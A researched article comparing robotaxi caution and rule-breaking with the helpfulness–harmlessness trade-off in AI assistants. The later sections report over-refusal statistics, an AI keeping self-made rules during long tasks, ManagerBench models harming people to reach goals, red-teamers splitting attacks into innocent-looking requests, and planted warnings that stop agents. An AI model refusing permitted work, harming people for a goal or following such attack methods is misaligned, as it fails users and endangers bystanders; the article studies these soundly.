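Parking is different because a car's registered owner pays the ticket, no matter who parked it. In 2024, Waymo received 589 parking tickets in San Francisco and $65,065 in fines, or about $110 a ticket. *Waymo's Robotaxis Have A Parking Problem* (Dnistran) reports $9,325 in fines in Austin since the service began there in 2024, including 63 tickets for parking in tow-away zones, 13 for unpaid meters and nine for double parking. Popular Science reports far fewer parking citations in Austin, only 20 by 23 June 2026. Even the higher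 total is less than $50 for each of the roughly 200 cars now in the city, so Waymo can easily afford to stop where it suits the passenger.

New DMV rules announced in April 2026 deal more directly with obstruction. Emergency officials can order companies to clear their cars from an area within two minutes. Companies must also provide a communication link with a 30-second response time. During the power cut, a San Francisco dispatcher spent 53 minutes on Waymo's hotline. Companies must report immobilised vehicles and hard braking, and the DMV can limit a fleet's size, speed or area when public safety requires it.

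The table compares what different kinds of conduct are likely to cost a company in California.

| Conduct | Likely consequence |
|---|---|
| Parking illegally | A fine, if an officer finds the car |
| Crossing a double yellow line in front of police | A notice, with no fine |
| Crossing the same line when no officer is there | Nothing |
| Becoming immobilised in the street | A report to the DMV |
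| Hesitating for 20 seconds at a junction | Nothing |

The penalties favor waiting on paper, because police can issue a notice for crossing the line even if nobody had to brake, while a company can defend a long stop by arguing that it was necessary for safety. But an officer will see very few of the crossings, and each one saves the passenger time. This gives a company a commercial reason to break minor rules when its own passengers gain. There is no evidence that Waymo or any other operator has deliberately set its software to do this.

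The state could remove much of this imbalance by requiring companies to report deliberate traffic violations as well as blockages. If a car crosses the line, the company would report why and whether anyone had to brake. It would also report how long a car waited if it stayed behind the truck, and how many vehicles it held up. The DMV could then charge companies for both violations and blockages, based on the danger or delay to other people.

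## Can routing and operating limits avoid the problem?

Routing and operating limits can keep a robotaxi out of situations it handles badly if the company knows beforehand where or when those situations will arise. These measures worked as a stopgap for Cruise's left turns in 2022, but worked poorly on freeways in 2026, when Waymo twice narrowed its limits and its cars still drove into closed lanes. Detours also carry risks, which can cancel much of the benefit.

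### How a router avoids a turn

A router represents the street network as a graph, in which junctions are points and streets are the links between them. Each link has a weight, usually the expected travel time, and a search algorithm finds the route with the lowest total. The router can also give each turn a weight, so that a left turn at a busy junction adds more to the total than a right turn there.

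Engineers can forbid a hard manoeuvre by deleting that turn from the graph, or they can put a price on it:

route cost = travel time + K × expected number of crashes.

Here K is the delay, in seconds, that the engineers would accept to prevent one crash. A ban is easy to check because no route can contain the turn, but it may add miles or cut off a street that has no other way in. A time penalty lets the car make the turn when every alternative is worse, but it requires an estimate of the risk at each junction. Both the ban and the penalty can vary with the time of day.

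Operating limits exclude certain types of road, hours of the day or weather conditions before the router searches for a route. In 2023, for example, Waymo's cars in San Francisco could use roads with speed limits of up to 45 mph. If every route to a destination breaks a limit, the company has to refuse the trip.

Routing and operating limits change how often the car needs a gap in traffic. A company could therefore, in principle, use them to reduce both hesitation and risky turns without adjusting the planner, which would still take gaps as readily as before.

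### One left turn or three right turns?

Suppose a robotaxi is heading north and needs to go west at a junction with a traffic light but no left-turn arrow. It can wait for a gap and turn left, or drive on for a block, turn right three times and cross the same junction heading west. If each block is 150 metres long, the detour adds 600 metres, or 0.37 miles.

The numbers in the table are invented, except for the ten-second wait. That is the average from the earlier formula for 900 oncoming vehicles an hour and a critical gap of 6.5 seconds, ignoring the effect of the signal.

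| | Left turn | Three right turns |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for a gap | 10 seconds | None |
| Extra driving and second wait at the light | None | 110 seconds |
| Crashes while turning, per million trips | 3.0 | 1.5 (three turns at 0.5) |
| Crashes while crossing the junction, per million trips | None | 0.6 (two crossings at 0.3) |
| Crashes on the extra 0.37 miles, per million trips | None | 0.4 |
| All crashes, per million trips | 3.0 | 2.5 |

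Each right turn has one-sixth the risk of the left turn, but the detour as a whole is only about 17% less risky. If each right turn had a risk of 0.7 per million instead of 0.5, perhaps because many people were using the crosswalks, the detour would be slightly riskier than the left turn.

The detour also takes 100 seconds longer and prevents one crash in 2 million trips. The router should therefore choose it only if K is above 200 million seconds, or a little over six years of delay per crash prevented. That much delay seems reasonable to prevent a death but absurd to prevent a scratched bumper, so the router needs estimates of crash severity as well as frequency.

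The detour makes more sense for a more cautious car. With a critical gap of 12 seconds, the car would wait 64 seconds on average to turn left, so the detour adds only 46 seconds. If oncoming traffic doubles to 1,800 vehicles an hour, the average wait rises to 13 minutes and the detour saves 11 minutes. Taking the detour also clears the lane for the vehicles behind.

The extra driving also burdens other drivers. If each of Waymo's 500,000 weekly rides included one such detour, the fleet would drive another 186,000 miles a week, much of it on side streets. That would add about 5% to its weekly mileage from early 2026.

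### Cruise's ban on unprotected left turns

Cruise temporarily banned unprotected left turns after a crash in San Francisco on 3 June 2022. One of its driverless cars had started turning left as another car approached in a lane for buses and right turns, at about 40 mph where the limit was 25 mph. Cruise's software predicted that the other car would turn right, into the path of the Cruise car. A safety feature called the reflexive planner braked hard to avoid a front-end collision, and the Cruise car stopped in the junction. The other driver went straight on and hit its right rear. McFarland, in *Cruise recalls its robotaxis after passenger injured in crash*, reported major damage and minor injuries to passengers.

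Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022) describes this as a choice between two risks, in which the software picked the one less likely to lead to a serious collision. Police found the other driver most at fault. Speed mattered because a driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 4 m/s² needs 32 metres to stop from 25 mph and 67 metres from 40 mph. But Cruise concluded that its next software release would have chosen a path that avoided the crash, so the earlier software's prediction was part of the cause.

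Cruise disabled unprotected left turns fleet-wide and confined its cars to a smaller area. On 6 July it released software with better predictions, then gradually allowed the turns again. The recall covered 80 vehicles. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2022), the company filed it after NHTSA suggested a recall was the right way to inform the public.

The ban suited this problem because maps show where unprotected left turns are, so Cruise could exclude them all at once. It also gave the company time to correct the prediction error, which rerouting couldn't fix. Cruise's filings don't describe the routes its cars took instead, so outsiders can't tell whether those routes were safer.

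The filings do show how hard it is to estimate the crash risk of a turn. Cruise counted one such crash in more than 123,560 driverless unprotected left turns, or about eight per million. Because that rate is based on a single crash, its 95% interval runs from 0.2 to 45 per million. The left turn in the example, at three per million, falls within that range, as does a turn ten times as dangerous. A router would need estimates from simulation or near misses to distinguish between them.

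### A detour with four left turns

A detour can also contain harder manoeuvres than the one it replaces. Tech Brew's *In San Francisco, robotaxis navigate more than just steep streets* describes a reporter's Waymo ride home from a convention centre in June 2023. At Golden Gate Park, the car needed to turn right towards the reporter's apartment, but it made four left turns instead. One of them crossed a lane of traffic that had slowed for a pedestrian. The traffic started moving again while the car was still turning, and other drivers honked.

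Aman Nalavade, a Waymo product manager, couldn't say exactly why the car had taken this route. He told Tech Brew that the router considers factors including traffic and which side of the road the passenger wants to get out on. Three left turns are normally enough to replace a right turn, so the car may have made the fourth to reach the correct side of the street.

This was one ride more than three years ago, so it is weak evidence of how Waymo chooses routes now. But it shows how a router can create a conflict by giving turns almost no penalty. The car might then have to force its way through traffic, or block it, at a junction it didn't need to enter.

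### Waymo on the freeway

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. It added Miami in May 2026 and Austin in September, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Freeway access made the service more useful for long trips. A ride to the airport or between distant districts can take much longer on local streets, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Policja spowalniała ruch. Robotaksówka Waymo próbowała ominąć radiowozy*.

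A car that is unsure what to do has fewer options on a freeway than on a city street, where it can often stop and ask remote staff. If it keeps driving at 70 mph during a ten-second exchange with them, it travels more than 300 metres. If it stops in its lane to wait, someone may hit it from behind. Andrew Hawkins, transportation editor of The Verge, described the delay in consulting remote staff as a particular difficulty of freeway driving in KJZZ's *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways. Here's why* (2026).

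Operating limits are an attractive remedy on freeways, and Waymo tried them repeatedly. It restricted freeway driving after its cars passed closed ramps in April 2026, but other cars entered construction zones in May, which led to recall 26E035. The company then halted freeway trips and updated its software. By 29 July, its cars were starting to use freeways again (Holt, 2026, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*).

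Waymo's cars soon had trouble with closed lanes again. AutoSpies, summarising the filing for recall 26E086, counts eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. None led to a collision or injury. Waymo had narrowed its operating limits on 6 November, so the three cars on 9 November presumably entered closed lanes on roads that the new limits still allowed. Eleven incidents in 40 days is a lot for a problem that a recall had addressed in June, but it isn't possible to calculate a failure rate without knowing how many closures the cars passed correctly.

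Also on 6 November, a Waymo car came up to a traffic break on Interstate 280. In a traffic break, police cars slow or hold the traffic behind them while a crew removes a hazard, in this case debris. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* describes a video in which the Waymo edges towards an opening beside the patrol cars and hesitates. An officer swerves into the gap, and the Waymo returns to the stopped traffic. The software may have treated the patrol cars as an obstacle to get round, although Waymo hasn't confirmed this.

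No map could have shown the traffic break in advance. Officers start one when they find debris, and the California Highway Patrol said it had not been in contact with Waymo before or after the incident. Planned construction is easier to avoid because the road agency knows about it days ahead, but Waymo has to receive the schedule and the crew has to keep to it. If workers put out their cones an hour early, a car that relies on the schedule will arrive at an unexpected closure.

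On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways. It called them an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered active construction zones. The agency cited the traffic break and an incident in which three cars entered a closure on US 101 near Burlingame. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* places the Burlingame incident in the week of 9 November, which would match the last three in the recall. SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up* dates a construction-zone entry to 5 November, so the two reports may describe different events.

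The DMV announced the ban on 17 November, and Waymo stopped driverless freeway trips in its other markets too. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The company filed recall 26E086 two days later, and the remedy for now is to keep the cars off freeways.

The ban and the nationwide halt were both still in force in late November. Hawkins told KJZZ that Waymo had already sent its fleet an update for the problems behind the ban, but this seems to be wrong. The Straits Times reported that the completed update covered police directions at junctions and that Waymo was still working on a fix for closed lanes. To return to California's freeways, the company must show the DMV that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard"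 warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reported that Waymo is still testing there with a specialist behind the wheel.

### Where do the freeway trips go?

A complete ban on freeway driving keeps driverless cars out of freeway construction zones, but most of the passengers still want to travel. Some will take a Waymo on surface streets, where its cars have about 67 injury crashes per 100 million miles. At that rate, a million ten-mile trips would involve about seven injury crashes. Waymo doesn't publish a comparable rate for freeways, which have no crosswalks or left turns across traffic. If the freeway rate is lower and the street route is just as long, the ban increases injury crashes on these trips. Other passengers will drive themselves or call a human driver, and human drivers have more injury crashes per mile than Waymo, according to the company's figures.

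The DMV could still be right to impose the ban. A car that enters a work zone at 65 mph could kill several unprotected people who have no say in the risk. The cars had hit nobody, but they kept making the same error after one recall and several restrictions. Injury rates would not show that danger until somebody was hurt.

### Limits for bad weather

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. A car that drives into deep water can lose control, so a cautious planner would have stopped.

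Waymo tightened its operating limits the same day. It used weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. These limits were an interim remedy for the recall, which covered 3,791 vehicles. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), a letter of 11 May, asked the company to describe the final remedy when it was ready.

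The interim limits did not keep Waymo's cars out of flooded streets. CBS News reports that Waymo paused its service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering them. The limits covered higher-speed roads, so the cars may have encountered flooding on slower ones, or the rain may have been heavier than forecast.

Weather limits depend on a forecast, which covers a wide area, while a flood may cover a single underpass. As an invented example, suppose a fleet would meet 20 flooded roads a year, and the company closes low-lying roads whenever the chance of heavy rain is above 30%. If 16 of the floods happen during those hours, the cars will still meet four. Lowering the threshold to 10% might reduce that to one, but the company would have to close the roads far more often, usually when there was no flood. Any car that meets one of the remaining floods still has to recognise the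 water and stop.

### School hours in Austin

School buses run to a timetable, so they are easier to avoid than floods or traffic breaks. The Austin school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road during school travel hours until they reliably stopped for buses, but Waymo refused. The illegal pass on 12 January 2026 happened during those hours.

CNA describes the request more narrowly, as a halt around schools at pick-up and drop-off times. That would have disrupted Waymo's service less but protected fewer children, because buses also pick them up on streets far from any school. The full request would have taken the cars off the road for more than eight hours a day, including both rush hours.

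A halt of a few weeks, until somebody had checked the fix, would have been a reasonable precaution. Waymo knew about the defect and when school buses ran, and its cars were still passing stopped buses after it had told the district that updates were in place. Waymo could argue that a halt could have increased violations if its passengers had travelled instead with human drivers who passed stopped buses more often, per bus, than its cars did. But it had not published that comparison. Waymo did restrict its service the following year, when its cars had trouble with floods and freeways.

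A router could also have avoided only the streets with bus stops, and only when buses were due. The district would have had to share its routes and report delays, and Waymo would have had to accept longer trips. This would have left much of the city open to Waymo's cars during rush hour.

Another incident shows the limits of keeping away from schools. At about 8:30 am on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car struck a nine-year-old in Santa Monica, California, moments after dropping off a passenger in front of an elementary school. According to the NTSB, the collision happened about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone. The child had run out from behind a double-parked SUV. Waymo says its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact.

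A ban on trips near schools would have kept this car away, but the passenger might have arrived in another car, whose driver might have braked later. Dropping passengers a few streets away would be better if those streets were quieter, but if every car did this, the children and double-parked cars would move there too.

### When is avoidance worthwhile?

Two quantities decide whether a limit reduces harm. Let H be the harm a hazard would cause without the limit, c the share of that harm the limit prevents, and D the harm that the detours add. The limit helps if

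c × H > D.

For Cruise's left turns, c was close to 1 because the company could find every such turn on a map. For traffic breaks, c is close to zero unless the company stops using freeways altogether, and then D includes the risk of every trip that moves to other roads. Companies can measure c by counting how often their cars still meet the hazard, as Waymo's did three times on 9 November. D is harder to measure because it includes crashes on the replacement routes and on trips that passengers make in other cars.

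## How does this compare with helpfulness and harmlessness in AI assistants?

Developers of AI assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT also have to balance two kinds of error. An assistant can help someone do harm, or it can refuse to answer an ordinary question. As with robotaxis, developers can trade one error for the other by moving a threshold, or reduce both by making the software better at telling harmless cases from dangerous ones. The two fields are much less alike in who bears the consequences of excessive caution and in how well anyone can measure the result.

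### Training for two aims

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022) describes an early version of this training. For helpfulness, paid workers compared two answers to the same request and chose the more helpful and honest one. For harmlessness, workers tried to provoke harmful answers (red-teaming) and compared the results. The researchers used these choices to train preference models, which score answers. They then used reinforcement learning to train the assistant to write answers that score well.

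Models trained only for helpfulness were far easier to provoke into harm than models trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness, which were still very helpful. Even so, Bai and colleagues wrote that the two aims "often stand in opposition".

*Safe RLHF* (2023) illustrates the conflict with two answers to a user who asks how to become a serial killer. One refuses and warns about the law, so it is more harmless. The other is more helpful because it is complete and well organised. A worker who has to pick one overall winner must decide how much each aim counts, so *Safe RLHF* has workers rank the answers twice, once for each aim. Meta's developers trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety for *Llama 2* (2023) because of the same tension. Some safe answers got high safety scores and low helpfulness scores, and some unsafe answers got the reverse.

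*Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) compared models trained on helpfulness, on harmlessness and on both, and found that the two goals still conflict within a jointly trained model. However, the harmlessness-trained models did better on tests that penalise answers that look helpful but are misleading or imprecise. Some training against harm can therefore also make an assistant more useful.

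### How researchers measure over-refusal

Over-refusal happens when an assistant refuses an acceptable request. *OR-Bench* (2024) gives two examples of requests that an assistant should answer. One is a question about Harry Potter's criminal history, and the other is a shopkeeper's question about which shoplifting methods to look out for.

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe prompts of ten types and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. Bocconi University's *Tackling exaggerated safety in large language models* gives the example that an assistant should say where to buy a can of coke but not a gram of coke. The unsafe prompts matter because an assistant could avoid refusing any safe prompt by answering everything.

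In 2023, Röttger and colleagues found systematic failures in leading models of the time. They attributed these to models fixating on certain words rather than meaning, so that a model might refuse to explain how to "kill" a computer process. OR-Bench generates its prompts automatically, which allows a much larger test. According to *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026), OR-Bench's results showed that models that refused more harmful requests also strongly tended to refuse more harmless ones. Both findings are about older models.

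*How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) points out that both benchmarks mostly test each prompt separately, so they can miss a model that answers a question and then refuses a paraphrase of it. Graders can also make the same mistake as the models they grade. *CourtGuard* (2026) notes that a human or automated judge may treat a safe prompt as dangerous because of a keyword.

### Refusal rates in late 2026

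Recent assistants refuse very few harmless requests in their developers' own tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on 1 September, reports tests in seven languages and 16 policy areas. Anthropic tested each model both alone and on its consumer site, claude.ai, where a system prompt gives the model standing instructions. The table converts Anthropic's harmless-response rates into error rates.

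| Model | Harmful requests mishandled, model alone | Harmful requests mishandled, claude.ai | Benign requests refused, model alone | Benign requests refused, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0.47% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.80% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.46% | 0.01% | 0.59% |

With the claude.ai system prompt, Fable 5.1 mishandles about an eleventh as many harmful requests as it does without the prompt, but it also begins to refuse some benign ones. Suppose that one in 1,000 sensitive requests is harmful (an invented figure). In a million sensitive requests, the prompt would then prevent about 49 harmful answers and cause about 3,400 needless refusals, or about 70 for each harmful answer prevented. By the threshold reasoning used for robotaxis, the prompt is worth having if a harmful answer is more than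 about 70 times as bad as a needless refusal.

The differences between models look more like a shift in the safety-progress frontier. On claude.ai, Fable 5.1 makes fewer errors of both kinds than Sonnet 5. It also refuses fewer benign requests than Fable 5 while mishandling about the same share of harmful ones. But without the system prompt, it mishandles more harmful requests than any other model in the table. Most of its gap with Opus 5 comes from questions about illegal drugs. In one case, the model declined to name a dose for an injection but described in detail how to inject more safely. Anthropic deliberately grades such answers strictly, so part of the 5.33% depends on where the graders set the threshold.

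Progress has not been steady. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, a commentary on an earlier card, reports that Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of benign requests, compared with 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5. When Anthropic tested hacking requests in its coding tool, Sonnet 5 refused malicious ones much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more benign ones.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a "Pareto improvement" over GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5, meaning Astra improved on safety or helpfulness without getting worse on the other. OpenAI says Astra is also less likely to add excessive or judgmental warnings. It built its main safety tests from conversations that earlier models had handled badly, so the scores don't represent ordinary use. Both companies wrote and graded their own tests, and neither company's tests show how often a typical user is refused.

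### When a classifier steps in

Anthropic's refusal rates also leave out the safeguards around the model. In Fable 5.1, a probe monitors the model's internal activity in every conversation and passes anything related to hacking to a separate classifier, which helps decide whether to block it. On most interfaces, a flagged request goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The user may still get an answer, but on hacking tasks Fable 5.1 performs almost exactly like the older model.

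Anthropic chose what it calls a "wider safety margin" because Fable 5.1 is better at hacking than its predecessors. It expects the classifiers to block some harmless uses "out of an abundance of caution", the phrase Waymo used for its confirmation requests at dark traffic signals. This fits the threshold formula, because a missed attack does more harm when the model is more capable. The classifiers have improved, so they block fewer harmless requests than Fable 5's did at launch, though still more than Opus 5's.

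When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, users complained that harmless messages triggered its safeguards, in some cases on the first turn. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks "Hello" in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* reports that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Despite the headline, that figure appears to include justified triggers as well as mistakes, so it isn't a false-alarm rate.

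Another of Fable 5's safeguards invisibly limited the model's usefulness for developing advanced language models, and Anthropic expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to the blogger thezvi in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Two days after introducing it, Anthropic replaced it with a version that tells the user when it triggers, according to Infobae's *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic* (2026).

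In November, Edwin Arbus of Anthropic attributed other complaints to an "excess of caution" inside the model. During a long task, Claude may make rules for itself and keep following them after they stop being useful. Anthropic has seen this in Fable 5 and Opus 5.5. Until it has a fix, Anthropic advises users to ask Claude to review its rules and drop those it no longer needs.

More false alarms are acceptable from a safeguard that only monitors. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* describes a system in which Claude assesses each conversation after answering. On Fable 5, it catches 78% of the conversations that a more expensive classifier flags, with a false-positive rate of 1%. If one conversation in 1,000 were harmful and that false-positive rate applied to the rest, there would be about 13 false alarms for every correct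 one. That would be too many if each alarm blocked a user, but here an alarm only sends the conversation for review.

### Between refusing and complying

OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (August 2025) describes a way to avoid an all-or-nothing choice between answering and refusing. Earlier training taught a model to judge whether the user's request was acceptable and then to answer or refuse. Safe-completion training is based on the safety of the model's answer instead. The model learns the safety policy from examples, and reinforcement learning then rewards it for being helpful and penalises unsafe content in proportion to its severity. Pointing the user to a safer alternative can also count as helpful.

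For example, a user might ask how much current it takes to ignite a firework. The question could come from a display technician or from somebody making a bomb. A model trained to make safe completions might explain the general principle and refer the user to the manufacturer's instructions, without giving a wiring plan. This answer would give a technician some help without helping a bomb-maker much.

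OpenAI compared GPT-5, which had this training, with o3, which learned to refuse. It reports that GPT-5 was substantially more helpful and was safer on requests with both harmful and legitimate uses, and that its remaining failures were less severe. The models also differ in other ways, but OpenAI's controlled experiments make the result more convincing.

An AI assistant that gives a partial answer is like a robotaxi that slows down while it checks a hazard, since both avoid committing fully to either choice. The weakness of this approach is that a series of partial answers can add up to a complete one.

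*Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave, also states that unhelpfulness is "never trivially 'safe'" and that excessive caution is as real a risk as harm. Anthropic wants Claude to weigh potential harms against the benefits of an answer, including its educational, creative and economic value. The document is a statement of intent and doesn't specify how much weight each error should get relative to the other, much as Waymo has published no weights for its Critic.

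### Where the comparison holds

Trade-offs between safety and performance occur throughout engineering. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) compares the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness to one in simple control systems, which perform worse on average when engineers make them robust to the worst case. Other articles compare cars and assistants directly. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* argues that both guess from statistics without understanding the situation, and likens a search engine completing a familiar phrase to a car braking for a shadow. A 2023 essay in Communications of the ACM says both struggle with cases unlike their training data.

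None of these works compares robotaxis' needless stops with AI assistants' needless refusals in detail. Most of the parallels below are therefore inferences from separate evidence on each, and no experiment has tested them.

A car that can tell a double-parked van from one waiting at a light makes fewer mistakes of both kinds, and so does an assistant that can tell a request about a can of coke from one about a gram of coke. Developers can also make a system more cautious when there are signs of risk in a particular case. OpenAI trained Astra so that it can refuse a broader range of requests from users flagged as potentially high-risk (*Safety overview*, 2026). Similarly, a car can slow down when a ball rolls into the street.

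AI assistants can also be restricted in scope, much as a robotaxi is limited to an operating domain. Fable 5.1 allows users to look for security flaws in source code but blocks the same work on compiled programs, because attackers often lack the source. Anthropic gives vetted organisations a less restricted version called Mythos 5.1. A classifier has to recognise a forbidden subject from the conversation, which is more like a robotaxi trying to avoid floods than one avoiding left turns, most of which it can find on a map. The classifier will therefore miss some forbidden requests and block some harmless ones.

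In both fields, a correction can also misfire by putting a reasonable aim ahead of something that should take priority. Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses partly because their software gave too much weight to keeping out of the way. Monash Lens' *The case for coding automated vehicles with human values* (2024) cites a mistake by Google's Gemini as a warning to designers of automated vehicles. The model depicted Nazi-era soldiers as people of colour after Google tried to reduce racial and gender stereotypes in its output.

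Both problems can arise in the same vehicle. *Vision and Language* (2026) examines driving planners that take instructions in words. Instructions like "stop" or "wait" are meant to prevent one kind of failure, but a planner that gives them too much weight may cause another by freezing at a junction, or by braking needlessly and getting hit from behind.

### Where it breaks down

When an AI assistant refuses a request, the user usually goes without an answer but can rephrase the question or try another assistant. A stopped robotaxi stays in the road, where it can block a fire engine, and the crew can't solve that by switching to another robotaxi. Waymo's Srikanth Thirumalai makes the related point in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that a physical system has no "refresh" button when it makes a mistake.

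This difference is shrinking as assistants take on longer tasks with real consequences. An agent that stops halfway through moving a company's records could leave them unusable. *ManagerBench* (2025) tested how models choose between achieving a goal and avoiding harm to people, with a control set in which the only harm was to objects. Most models either harmed people to reach the goal or were so cautious that they gave up the goal to protect objects. The test used 2025 models in written scenarios, so the result is weak evidence of how often agents in use today freeze.

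Overcaution also affects different people in the two cases. An assistant's needless refusal mostly harms the user, who can switch to a competitor, so the developer has a commercial reason to avoid it. Much of the burden of an overcautious robotaxi falls on people who never chose the service. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, emergency crews in San Francisco and Austin are in effect subsidising the industry. Competition alone is therefore more likely to correct an assistant's overcaution than a robotaxi's. When an assistant helps with an attack, however, the victims are bystanders who never agreed to the risk, like a pedestrian hit by a car.

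The worst outcomes differ too, because a single harmful answer could in principle endanger far more people than a bad turn at one junction. Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. OpenAI says that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. IEEE Spectrum's contrast between a language model that may produce nonsense and a car that can kill is therefore out of date. These dangers justify a very low threshold for refusing questions on a few subjects, but not on harmless ones such as Harry Potter.

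Assistants also face users who disguise what they want. Testers from Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours trying to get Fable 5.1 to help with attacks on known security flaws. In ten cases they split an attack into requests that each looked defensive or educational. Four of these produced a working attack, but only with the help of a second, less capable model. Attackers can also keep trying. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI therefore has a test that Astra passes only if it resists every attempt in a series.

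Pedestrians and drivers may exploit a robotaxi's caution, even though most have no reason to trick it into a crash. One man kept a Waymo in place for six minutes by standing close to it. *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* describes a similar problem with AI agents, in which an attacker plants a false warning in material that an agent reads and the agent abstains from a harmless task. More risk-averse instructions made the agents easier to stop this way. A developer who makes an assistant more cautious to keep attackers out could therefore give them another way to disrupt it.

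Finally, human drivers' crash rate gives Waymo a benchmark to beat, though an imperfect one. Interconnects' *Cruise's collisions and adapting to AI* argues against judging self-driving cars and other AI systems only by comparison with the people they replace. Assistants lack even this imperfect benchmark. Anthropic's table compares Fable 5.1 with other Claude models, not with pharmacists or librarians answering the same questions.

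A developer can instead assess how much an answer adds to what a person could already do. Anthropic did this with the four working attacks, which it expects less capable models could have produced without Fable 5.1. This is a judgement about what would have happened otherwise, and outsiders have no equivalent of a police crash record to check it against. The tests also change between releases, and OpenAI warns against comparing scores across its system cards, so a fall in a developer's refusal rate may reflect new questions as much as a better model.
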